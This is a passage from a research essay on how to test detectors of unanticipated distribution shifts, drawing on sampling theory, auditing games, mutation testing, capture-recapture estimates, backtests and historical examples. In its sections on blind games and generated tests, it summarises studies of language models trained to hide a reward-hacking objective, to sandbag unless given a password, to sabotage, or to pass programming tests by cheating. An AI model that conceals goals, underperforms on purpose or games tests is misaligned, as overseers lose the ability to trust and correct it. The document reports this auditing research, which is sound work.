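If developers can't rule out bad shifts by assumption, they could try sampling them. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) studies how many sampled domains a classifier needs in order to work on unseen ones. For example, a learner might collect data from several randomly chosen hospitals and pick the rule whose worst error across them is lowest. The paper assumes that some permitted rule has a reasonably low error, say 25%, in every hospital. With enough hospitals in the sample, the chosen rule is then very likely to have an error below a slightly higher limit, say 30%, in all but a small share of hospitals.

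The number of hospitals required depends on what Dwork and colleagues call the domain shattering dimension. This is the largest number of domains for which the permitted rules can produce every pattern of success and failure, where success means an error below 25% and failure an error above 30%. It is at most on the order of d·log(1/m), where d is again the VC dimension and m is the margin between the two limits, here 0.05. The theorem holds however much or little the hospitals resemble each other. It guarantees low error in nearly every hospital, which is stronger than a low average, since a rule that is perfect in three-quarters of hospitals and always wrong in the rest has an average error of 25%.

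The theorem is about classifiers, but one could apply it to detectors by treating "flag" and "accept" as the two labels. It would then require a single detector that works on every shift in the family. Such a detector might exist for changes of hospital, but it can't exist for all possible shifts, since every detector misses shifts that stay within the inputs it accepts.

For a finished detector, a simpler calculation shows how much a successful test can establish. Suppose shifts were random draws from one pool, and count a shift as caught if the detector flags at least 90% of its inputs. If a share p of the pool escapes the detector, the probability that it catches all of n tested shifts is

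(1 − p)^n.

If a detector misses 26% of the shifts in a pool, it has about a 5% chance of catching all ten shifts drawn at random from that pool. So if a detector has caught all ten, up to about 26% of the pool could still escape it, at 95% confidence.

| Shifts tested, all caught | Share of the pool that could still escape |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
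| 299 | 1% |

The number of images doesn't appear in the formula. With a hundred thousand images per shift, the tester would know more precisely whether the detector caught each of the ten shifts, but would still have only ten shifts. Camelyon17 has a single test hospital, so even a perfect detector would be in the first row. A single miss also weakens the result considerably, since a detector that catches nine out of ten could still miss up to 39% of the pool. Ten strengths of blur would count for little more than one shift, because a detector that catches one of them will probably catch most of the others.

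Even these figures are too optimistic for unanticipated shifts, because testers don't draw shifts at random. They test the ones they can think of, and the detector's builders have usually thought of the same ones. Suppose a pool contains 100 shifts, of which people can think of 60. The builders have made sure that the detector catches those 60, but it misses the other 40. A tester who picks any ten of the 60 will see the detector catch them all and conclude that it misses at most 26% of the pool, when it actually misses 40%. If the tester had drawn ten at random from the whole pool, the detector would have caught them all less than 1% of the time.

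Drawing at random from the whole pool would require either a list, which can't include shifts that nobody has thought of, or a process that produces shifts without anyone having to think of them. The pool also changes over time. No sample taken in 1950 could have included patients whose brains a future technology might repair. The calculation also counts every shift equally, although the few that the detector misses could be the most frequent or the most harmful. Detectors that work on some known shifts fail on others, which suggests that a detector can perform much worse on untested shifts than on tested ones.

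### A matter of degree

Koen Holtman, who criticised HappyFaces, had earlier asked Armstrong how optimistic he was about detecting splintering. Holtman thought that measures of uncertainty were very good at suppressing many kinds of failure. But he warned that anyone who expected a guarantee that the system would detect every unknown danger before it could do harm would be disappointed. Armstrong replied that he was thinking about how to automate the handling of these situations. He said detection would be part of that process and was "not a Boolean yes/no, but a matter of degree".

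Holtman's warning is mathematically correct, and it applies to graded scores too. When the verdicts change but the inputs don't, every score keeps its old distribution, however finely it is graded. The same is true of the shifts that Zhang and colleagues constructed.

A graded score is useful when a shift changes the scores only slightly. Suppose a detector flags inputs above the 95th percentile of ordinary scores, and a shift moves typical inputs from the 50th percentile to the 85th. Most of them would pass unflagged, but a system whose caution rises with the score would act more carefully. Armstrong's emphasis on handling also makes sense, because the damage from a missed shift depends on what the system does next, as the late handovers in CoinRun showed.

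In the same exchange, Holtman distinguished two causes of splintering. One is a change in the inputs. For example, a classifier trained on black cats and white dogs may learn to go by colour and then be shown a white cat. The other is a change in the system itself, when it revises the features it uses to describe the world. Armstrong doubted that the distinction mattered much, since the remedies for one might work for the other. Holtman answered that the two call for different kinds of prevention, even if the options are similar once splintering has happened.

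The distinction does matter for guarantees, because the theorems on learnability and abstention fix the set of possible inputs at the start. If the rube sorter gains a metal sensor, a guarantee proved for images doesn't automatically cover images combined with sensor readings. However, the sensor lets a detector tell vanadium rubes from palladium ones.

To prevent splintering of the second kind, Holtman recommends defining the reward only in terms of things that the system's revisions don't change, such as the readings of particular physical sensors. This would keep the sorter's reward stable when it learned about metals. But if the owner wanted the rubes for their palladium, a sorter with a reward based only on the camera would keep accepting vanadium rubes even after it had learned to recognise them.

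## Can hidden, planted or generated shifts stand in for unforeseen ones?

Testers can't sample at random from a pool that includes shifts nobody has imagined, but they can keep a shift secret from the detector's builders or have a program generate shifts that nobody picked individually. Such a shift is as new to the builders as an unforeseen one. Somebody still chose the shift or the program, though, and may have overlooked the same things as the builders.

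### Holding out a whole family

OD-test, from Shafaei and colleagues, tunes a detector on one set of outliers and tests it on another. Both sets can still belong to the same shift family. If the ordinary data are handwritten digits, for example, clothing and printed letters are both new classes. A stricter test holds out the whole family:

1. Sort the known shifts into families by cause, such as new classes, corruptions and adversarial attacks.
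2. Choose one family and keep all its datasets away from the builders while they train the detector and choose its settings and threshold.
3. Freeze the detector and test it on the missing family.
4. Repeat for the other families and report each result separately.

Holding out one dataset at a time is a weaker test, though still much harder than an ordinary one. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to recognise malicious prompts, including prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent processes, such as emails. The data consisted of 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. A probe on a Llama model had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when it was tested on each dataset after training only on the others. The share of pairs of one malicious and one harmless prompt that the probe ranked wrongly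 therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the AUROC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

The probes had partly learned to recognise the datasets. A separate classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, and many datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognising the dataset often revealed the label. This doesn't fully explain the gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both malicious and benign prompts.

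Fomin also measured which features the shortcut relied on. If w is a feature's weight in the full classifier and w₋ᵢ its weight after retraining without dataset i, the feature's retention is

r = min over i of (w₋ᵢ / w).

If removing one collection of emails cuts a feature's weight from 2.0 to 0.2, the feature has a retention of at most 0.1, so its value depends on that collection. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the training examples, didn't close the gap.

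Holding out a dataset doesn't help much if a similar one stays in training. Fomin merged two collections of attacks on a password game because they used identical system prompts. Similarly, a probe tested on a held-out dataset of harmful requests can still learn about harmful requests from the other datasets. Holding out a type of attack can also fail if the test examples come from the same datasets as the training examples. Fomin points out that this was true of an earlier detector, TaskTracker, so the formatting could still have helped it on unfamiliar types of attack. A strict test has to hold out both the type of attack and the datasets it came from.

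Even then, a detector's design can reflect knowledge of a family. Guille-Escuret and colleagues used ODIN's default settings to avoid tuning it on outliers, but they note that other researchers had chosen those settings by testing on new classes. New classes are therefore not a completely held-out family for ODIN, no matter what data the tester removes.

There are also few families to hold out, and all of them come from somebody's list. BROAD has five, and its thousands of images don't make up for having so few families, as the sampling theory for shifts showed. A family can be too broad to give one meaningful score. *TASTE* (2026) found that detection performance varied substantially between types of corruption, so a good average for corruptions may hide a failure on one of them.

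### Blind games

In a blind game, one team designs a problem and another has to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 using a language model with a reward-hacking objective, which was to earn reward in ways its designers didn't intend, and they trained the model to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

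This result is encouraging because the teams identified something nobody had described to them. But all four teams looked for the same objective, so the game is only one test case, like a detector test with many images from one hospital. The teams also can't replay the game, because they now know the answer.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start fresh on each attempt. One agent solved the same game in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. In another test, a different agent found 7 of 10 behaviours researchers had planted in models. Anthropic warns that it used the original game both to develop and to test the first agent, and that planted behaviours may not resemble those that arise naturally.

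Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark shows how much the method of planting matters. Its 56 models each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make up to ten guesses per attempt.

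Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, while the hardest had learned it from example conversations and then received stronger training not to confess it. Tools that examine a model's internal workings raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by about 4 points on models with the stronger training. Someone who tested only on the easiest group would have recommended these tools without learning that they lower success on other models.

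The benchmark also showed that an agent can find evidence without understanding it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A tool picked up internal features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions and missed the cheating. A splintering detector could likewise fail in practice if it flags a vanadium rube but the inspector sees nothing wrong with it.

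Games also need harmless decoys, because otherwise a team that always raises the alarm will win. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included them. A red team trained some models to underperform on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password, and gave others harmless but odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had to work out which models had been trained to underperform, and it got most of them wrong. The odd habits set off its deception probes. The most useful check was to train each model on one correct answer, which restored full performance in all the underperforming models but sometimes also improved the harmless ones.

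Taylor and colleagues later found other methods that looked promising, but by then they knew which models were which, so they don't count this as strong evidence that the blue team could have won. The same caution applies to any detector that its builders adjust after seeing the shift.

The defenders did better in a game that Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A researcher working with an automated auditing agent correctly classified five models, three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless, within two hours. Random guessing would do this once in 32 games. However, the saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they did, and the researcher knew to look for sabotage, whereas an owner facing an unanticipated shift doesn't know what to look for.

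None of these games tested a splintering detector, which looks for new situations rather than hidden behaviour in a model. But the format is easy to adapt. The builders of the rube detector would hand over a frozen version with its threshold already set. A separate team would secretly prepare, say, twenty deliveries, ten with a change that matters to the owner and ten with a harmless one, such as a new lamp above the conveyor belt. A referee would record detections and false alarms. Once the results are out, the twenty changes are known, so the next game needs new ones.

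Secrecy removes one source of overconfidence, since the builders can't prepare for the particular shifts being tested, but it doesn't make the secret team more imaginative. Outsiders, such as a metallurgist for the rubes or a transplant surgeon for the hospital system, should help, though only with shifts they can think of.

### Searching for missed inputs

Instead of choosing test cases by hand, a tester can have a program search for inputs that the detector misses. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, call their version EvG, short for "evaluation via generation". It works like this:

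1. Choose a generator g that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. One generator rotates, moves, stretches or skews an existing outlier, another changes its colours, and a third is a neural network that produces new images like those in a set of outliers.
2. Generate an image and record the detector's suspicion score f(g(z)).
3. Change z slightly and score the new image. If the score is lower, keep the change. If it is higher by Δ, keep the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a constant.
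4. Repeat many times and save the image with the lowest score.

The search sometimes accepts a worse image, which keeps it from getting stuck. Yoon and colleagues set T to 1 and scaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary images, so the search accepts a step one standard deviation worse about 37% of the time. They ran 5,000 searches of 2,000 steps each.

The ordinary images were small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the outliers were house numbers. The table shows the AUROC of four detectors, first on the normal test images and then on the images found by the search.

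| Detector | Normal test | Rotated, moved or stretched | Recoloured | Newly generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.997 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |

These detectors score almost the same on the normal test but differ more under the search. Mahalanobis, for example, accepted pink and cyan house numbers as ordinary. CSI did best, probably because its training used changes of position and colour similar to those in the search. But when the outliers were faces, its AUROC fell from 0.890 on the normal test to 0.484 on newly generated images.

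These scores measure performance on the worst cases the search found, so a low AUROC doesn't mean that the detector will often fail in use. Images that fool one detector also may not fool another. Outlier Exposure and CSI, which work differently, each caught most of the images that had fooled the other. Testers therefore need to run a new search for each detector, and combining detectors of different types may help.

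The main limitation is the generator, which produced only house numbers and faces in this search. EvG therefore tests a detector more thoroughly within a known shift but doesn't discover new kinds of shift. Yoon and colleagues could also assume that every generated image was an outlier. In a splintering test, a person would have to judge whether each image puts the concept in doubt. A slightly rotated rube is still a rube, so a detector that accepts it hasn't made a mistake.

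Language models can produce a wider range of situations. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one model to write test cases for another and found tens of thousands of failures, from insults to leaked training data. The paper doesn't claim that this method finds every critical oversight. In *AuditBench*, an agent that could only chat with the models succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Letting it choose the opening words of a model's reply didn't help by itself, but when a second language model wrote many varied prompts and openings, success rose to 51.6%. A similar tool that had the models continue raw text reached 58.0%.

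People still steer much of this search. Petri, an automated auditing tool, turns short instructions into whole conversations, and its default instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. Sheshadri and colleagues found that Petri's results helped agents identify some behaviours but drew their attention away from others. Agents identified a model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts with Petri's results, compared with 17 without them. They identified a hidden concern about animal welfare in 37 attempts with the results and 60 without them.

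Generating more situations also means more results to read. In Treutlein and colleagues' game, Petri used about 700 instructions to produce about 2,100 conversations per audit. Summaries of individual conversations almost always identified the sabotage when it occurred, but the overall report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher found the other two by reading the most suspicious conversations. Averages could hide a rare splintered case in the same way.

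Generated situations can also look artificial, and a detector might then respond to the artificial style instead of the shift. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) tested how easy it was to tell Petri's conversations from real ones. Giving Petri real system prompts, tools and code raised its "realism win rate" from 4.6% to 32.8% in tests for reward hacking. The models cheated about as often as before, so the artificial style doesn't seem to have changed the result much, at least in these tests.

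A language model might suggest a shift the builders missed, such as a patient on a heart-lung machine. It can do this easily because people have written about such patients. It is harder to test whether the model could suggest a situation nobody has described, since a person would have to recognise the suggestion as relevant.

### Inspecting rival readings

The search can also start from the training labels. A person inspects the inputs on which rival classifiers disagree and uses them to test a separate detector. Disagreement detectors such as ACE also use rival classifiers, but for detection rather than to find test inputs.

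In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman demonstrate this by recreating an old and probably untrue story about a tank detector that had learned to recognise the weather. They trained a classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. It separated the training pictures perfectly but failed on new ones where brightness and tanks no longer went together. Aligned AI's algorithm then produced a second classifier that also fitted the labels. The two pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most were enough to show that one was using brightness and the other was recognising tanks.

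This is attractive because the person only has to recognise brightness in a picture, which is easier than naming it in advance. A tester could then collect more dark pictures of tanks and check whether the detector flags them. Leask and colleagues give only this example, without error rates, so we don't know how often the second reading is sensible. They also had unlabelled pictures for which brightness and the presence of a tank would give different labels. Without such pictures, the tester would have to generate them, perhaps with a search like EvG's that looks for strong disagreement instead of a low suspicion score.

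If the tester can describe the features, it also helps to list the combinations missing from training. Rubes and bleggs differ in colour, shape, surface and glow. Four features with two values each give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, of which training contains two. The other 14, such as a red furred cube, are possible test cases. With metal as a fifth feature, there are 32 combinations and 30 possible test cases. A tester who doesn't know about metal can try all 14 visible combinations and still miss an ordinary-looking rube with vanadium inside.

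Rival classifiers that only receive camera images would also miss that rube. Another team should produce the rival readings, preferably with a different type of model and other sources of information, so that the test doesn't favour detectors that themselves compare rival classifiers.

### Do planted faults predict real ones?

Software engineers have faced a similar question for decades, since they want to know whether their tests will catch faults they haven't identified. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small fault, such as a deleted line or a "less than" in place of a "greater than". The share of mutants that the tests catch is the mutation score. The mutants correspond to planted shifts, and the tests to a splintering detector.

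Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared 230,000 mutants with 357 real faults from five Java programs. For 73% of the real faults, adding the test that exposed the fault also caught more mutants, which suggests that writing tests to catch mutants would often catch real faults too. Test suites with higher mutation scores were also more likely to detect real faults.

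The remaining 95 faults are more relevant to unanticipated shifts. Just and colleagues judged that better versions of existing mutations would cover 25 of them and new types of mutation another 7. They found no obvious mutation that would help with the other 63, more than a sixth of all the faults, so producing more mutants of the same types wouldn't have covered them.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, are more sceptical. They point out that larger test sets catch more mutants and more real faults simply because they are larger. Across Java and C programs, the correlation between mutation score and real fault detection was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75. Among test sets of the same size, it fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

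A comparison of detectors could make the same mistake. Three useless detectors that flag 5%, 20% and 50% of all inputs at random would catch those same shares of both planted and real shifts, so the two detection rates would be perfectly correlated. Researchers have to compare detectors at the same false-alarm rate to find out whether performance on planted shifts predicts performance on real ones.

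Mutants can be useful despite the weak correlation. Papadakis and colleagues compared the tenth of test sets with the highest mutation scores against random sets of the same size. They found no significant benefit for 40% of the Java faults and 13% of the C faults. For the other faults, the high-scoring sets improved detection by 11% on average in the Java programs and 46% in the C programs. They conclude that mutants are a good guide for improving tests but an unreliable substitute for real faults in experiments. Planted shifts may well be similarly useful for finding and fixing weaknesses in a detector, even if the detector's final score is a poor predictor of its performance on the next shift.

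Who plants the faults may also matter. Andrews (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, whereas faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. A red team trying to win may likewise produce harder shifts than those that occur in use, so failing a blind game doesn't prove that a detector would fail in use.

Both of the larger studies used faults that developers had already found and fixed. Just and colleagues began with 1,179 possible bug fixes and kept only the faults they could reproduce and isolate. Their 73% figure therefore applies only to known faults, and faults that nobody has found may be less like mutants. The repaired program also provides a correct answer for each fault, but a splintered concept may not have one.

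### Estimating how many shifts are missing

If two teams list possible shifts independently, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many shifts both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces the method's use in software inspection to Eick and colleagues, who treated the defects found by each inspector as one catch.

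Suppose one team lists 40 shifts that could affect the hospital system and another lists 30, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40 shifts, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all shifts, its list of 30 implies a total of

N = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100.

Together the teams have listed 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different shifts, so the estimate is that 42 are missing. A correction by Chapman for small samples gives

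N = (41 × 31) / 13 − 1 ≈ 97,

or 39 missing. With such short lists, the usual 95% interval for the total runs from about 65 to 129, and even that interval assumes that the teams work independently.

Teams with similar training tend to think of the same shifts, which makes the estimated total too low. Suppose there are 200 shifts. Independent teams that list 40 and 30 of them would have about 40 × 30 / 200 = 6 in common. If similar thinking doubles the overlap to 12, the estimate falls to 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The teams would conclude that 42 shifts are missing from both lists when the true number is 142. Another thousand shifts that neither team could think of would not change either list, so they would not change the estimate.

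The estimate will instead be too high if the teams divide the work, so that one considers equipment and the other patients, because their lists will have little in common. The teams also have to decide when two entries describe the same shift, for example whether "new scanner" is the same as "change in image quality". If they fail to recognise 4 of their 12 matches, the estimate rises from 100 to 150.

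Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture by estimating how many actions by AI agents were missing from incomplete logs when the true total was known. In the main experiment, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, after Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of data problems. This worked because the estimate combined two activity logs with a very different source, a record of what the agents had changed by the end. With the activity logs alone, which lost data at the same time, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

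Such a failure may not be visible in the result. In a simulation, Theodoro made the activity logs lose slightly more of the actions that the final record couldn't show. When the loss of those actions was a fifth higher, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. Unanticipated shifts are similar, because those that one team misses are often ones the other team would miss too.

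The two lists of shifts should therefore come from people with very different knowledge, such as the system's engineers and the nurses who work with its patients. If the lists barely overlap even though both groups considered the whole system and matched their entries carefully, the groups have probably missed many shifts and should keep looking. A large overlap is less informative, because it could mean that the lists are nearly complete or that the groups think alike. The estimate also treats all shifts as equally important and doesn't identify the missing ones.

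## What can be learned from real past shifts and from deployment?

Historical data and deployment can both test a detector on shifts that nobody anticipated. A tester can give the detector only the information available at some past date, then check what it flags in data from the following years. Or the tester can deploy the detector and record what it catches and misses. Either way, someone has to recognise a shift afterwards before it can count as a hit or a miss.

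### Backtests

A test on past data is called a backtest. For a detector, it has four steps:

1. Choose a past date, and train the monitored system and the detector only on data from before it.
2. Set the threshold using other data from the same period.
3. Freeze everything, and run the detector on the later data in the order in which they arrived.
4. Compare its flags with what went wrong, or with the cases that people came to doubt.

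*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) did this for classifiers, without a detector. It trained them on older data and tested them on later data from five datasets. The table shows the results of ordinary training. Scores are accuracy in percent, except for predicting deaths in hospital, which is scored by AUROC times 100.

| Task | New data from the training period | Data from later years |
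|---|---|---|
| Identify gender in US school yearbook photos | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Classify land use from satellites | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Predict readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Predict death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Sort news headlines by topic | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Sort research preprints by field | 53.8 | 45.9 |

None of the 13 training methods compared was consistently better than ordinary training. The preprints are the closest example of splintering. Work on attacking neural networks was at first mostly a topic for security researchers, and later became more common in machine learning. A paper on these attacks could reasonably go in either category, and the usual choice changed over time.

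A tester could run a detector on these datasets and score its flags year by year. The yearbook photos would be a good check on detectors that simply flag more as time passes, because models trained on photos from before 1970 did better on photos from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986. However, Yao and colleagues, like WILDS, chose only datasets where performance drops, which excludes harmless changes. They also required the drop to be gradual, so sudden changes are missing too.

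Newer tests still mostly score models rather than detectors, and *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) notes that most of them only measure performance at separate points in time. Some tests described as temporal don't use data that changed over time. For example, *OODD* (2025) reports results for a detector under "temporal drift", but the drift consists of three standard outlier sets (textures, scenes and house numbers) shown one after another.

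*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) comes closer to a real backtest. It trains a model on loans issued through 2009, then goes through the loans of 2010 to 2018 one year at a time. Each year, it measures drift against recent history, typically the last three years, and any correction affects only later years. This moving comparison has the weakness that Armstrong identified in chains of small steps, because a concept can break down over ten years without changing much in any three. Comparing every year with 2009 would avoid this, but might eventually flag almost everything. A tester could run both comparisons and report them separately.

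Security researchers have worked on detectors for longer, because attackers keep changing their methods. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes Transcend, a line of work on identifying inputs that a deployed classifier should reject instead of classifying. It also notes that most security datasets are unsuitable for studying drift because they lack usable dates, and no way of splitting a single snapshot can make up for the missing dates.

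### Leakage from the future

A backtest is misleading if information from the later period reaches the detector. In the simplest case, the training data contain examples newer than some of the test data. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* lists this among the errors that invalidate a large share of published detection results.

Leakage can also happen over a few hours. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, this fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. Doctors who suspect sepsis order tests and treatments, which appear in the patient's record, so the model had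 partly learned to detect the doctors' suspicion. A splintering detector that reads hospital notes could similarly learn to flag patients whose doctors have called the ethics committee. It would then do well on past cases while flagging only what people had already noticed.

Language models are especially prone to leakage because they have read about later events. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites evidence that models recall economic data from after a cutoff date even when told to respect it. In another study it cites, telling a model to ignore what it knew still left a 52% gap to true ignorance. The only safe remedy for a detector built on a language model is to train the model only on text from before the cutoff. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) gives the formal condition that the test text must be statistically independent of the training text.

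The designers' own knowledge is harder to remove. Someone who builds a loan monitor today knows about the 2008 financial crisis and will choose the monitor's inputs accordingly, even if the training data stop in 2006. Builders can partly remedy this by freezing the detector's design before another team picks the historical episode for the test. They then won't know which episode to design for, though they will still have lived through it or read about it.

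### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

Sudden events can serve as natural tests of systems already in use. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts before and after each hospital system's first case of COVID-19. The table gives daily figures for selected weeks, with shares calculated to one decimal place.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
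|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

Even a simple monitor could have detected this change, but one that counted alerts would have done so a week later than one that tracked the share of patients with an alert. In the eight weeks before the first case, the count ranged from 863 to 983 alerts a day and the share from 8.5% to 9.6%. One week after the first case, the share was already above its earlier range, while the count was still within its own.

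Nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital were the first to notice a problem, and they reported too many alerts. The hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient.

The nurses' complaints and the counts don't establish that the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have needed an alert. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They add that even correct alerts might have been inappropriate, because hospitals had designed many of their responses to sepsis around bacterial infections. The case resembles splintering because, before the pandemic, patients who had sepsis nearly always needed the usual sepsis response, whereas a patient with a severe viral infection could have sepsis without needing that response.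 A change in the alert rate is a reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to determine which of these explanations is right.

For the purpose of counting shifts, the 24 hospitals provide only one test, because they all went through the same pandemic.

### Death after the ventilator

To backtest a detector on values, a tester needs a concept that people later had to revise. The concept of death is a good candidate because the dates are well known. In 1952, during a polio epidemic in Copenhagen, doctors and medical students kept paralysed patients alive by pumping air into their lungs by hand. Machines soon took over, and they could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped functioning.

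| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1952 | Doctors in Copenhagen ventilate large numbers of polio patients |
| 1957 | Pope Pius XII, answering questions from anaesthetists, leaves it to doctors to define the moment of death |
| 1959 | The French neurologists Mollaret and Goulon describe patients in a state "beyond coma" |
| 1968 | A committee at Harvard proposes permanent loss of brain function as a criterion for death |
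| 1981 | A model law for US states accepts either the end of circulation and breathing or the end of all brain function |

Suppose a system learned the concept "dead" from hospital records up to 1950. It should have flagged the first patient whose heart was beating but who had no reflexes and couldn't breathe without a ventilator. It shouldn't have flagged the many polio patients who were on ventilators but awake, since nobody doubted that they were alive. These patients make a good control because the technology was just as new for them.

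The choice of date affects the score. If the tester counts a case as splintered only from 1968, when the committee proposed a new criterion, a detector that first raised a flag in 1955 gets 13 years of false alarms, or 26 if the tester uses the 1981 law. The fairest date is when the old signs of death first conflicted in a patient, though no one may have recorded it. The anaesthetists' questions show that doctors were in doubt by 1957 at the latest, so they would have learned nothing new from a later flag.

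Hindsight also influences which data a tester includes. A tester who knows how the concept later changed will want a column for brain activity, but ordinary hospital records from 1950 rarely contained one. Adding it makes the conflict with the heartbeat obvious, much as a metal sensor would for the vanadium rubes. A fair test would use the records as hospital staff kept them, so the detector would have to work with reflexes, breathing and responsiveness.

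A bigger problem is that the tester picked this episode because it ended in a new definition. Suppose hospitals adopted 200 new technologies over the century and 4 of them led people to revise a concept (these numbers are invented). A detector that flags those 4 and 60 of the others would score 100% on a test that included only the 4, though only 1 in 16 of its flags would be right. The tester therefore needs a sample of technologies chosen without regard to what happened next, including some that caused concern at the time but didn't lead anyone to revise a concept.

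The tester also shouldn't require the detector to predict which definition of death the law would adopt. Some religious communities still don't accept brain death, and a detector that flagged the concept of death in 1955 would have succeeded whichever definition people later preferred. Even with these precautions, death is only one test case. The history of law and medicine contains others, but only the breakdowns that people eventually recognised.

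### Language models that stop in the past

Running such a test with a language model requires a model that doesn't know how things turned out. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built 18 historical models to study moral change. They further trained each of two sizes of Llama 3, a modern model, on texts from one century at a time, from the 13th to the 21st. They measured each model's values on 19 dimensions, using questions about moral dilemmas and world views.

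*ProgressGym* sets three tasks for an algorithm: tracking values as they change from century to century, predicting how they will change next, and interacting with simulated people without holding back their moral progress. None of these tasks requires flagging questions on which the old values no longer give a clear answer, but such a task could be added. The detector would receive the answers from one century's model and have to pick out the questions that the next century's model answers differently.

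However, the results would be hard to trust. Llama 3 had already been trained on modern text, so the model for the 18th century may contain information about the later abolition of slavery. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that their models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. With one step per century, the entire ventilator example falls within a single step.

Later projects avoid the first problem by training from scratch on old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) does the same with pre-1918 Polish text and lists other families of models whose training text ends at a fixed date. One family, Ranke-4B, has versions with end dates between 1913 and 1946, and another has a version for every year from 1999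 to 2024. A model with a 1946 end date would suit the ventilator test well.

Later knowledge is hard to keep out even then. Scanned books contain modern library stamps and catalogue notes, which Luo and colleagues tried to filter out. Teaching a model to follow instructions can also introduce later knowledge, because developers usually use examples written by modern people or models. Luo and colleagues therefore built every answer from a historical passage, using only words in that passage plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". They still used a modern model to write some questions, which people then checked. Another team's model, whose knowledge was supposed to stop in 1930, correctly named the US president in 1936.

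To check for leaks, Luo and colleagues measured how surprised the models were by 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The measure is

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / (length of the description in bytes),

where P is the probability that the model gives to a short description of the event and its year. Historical models became more surprised by events after their end dates, while a modern Llama model stayed comparatively level.

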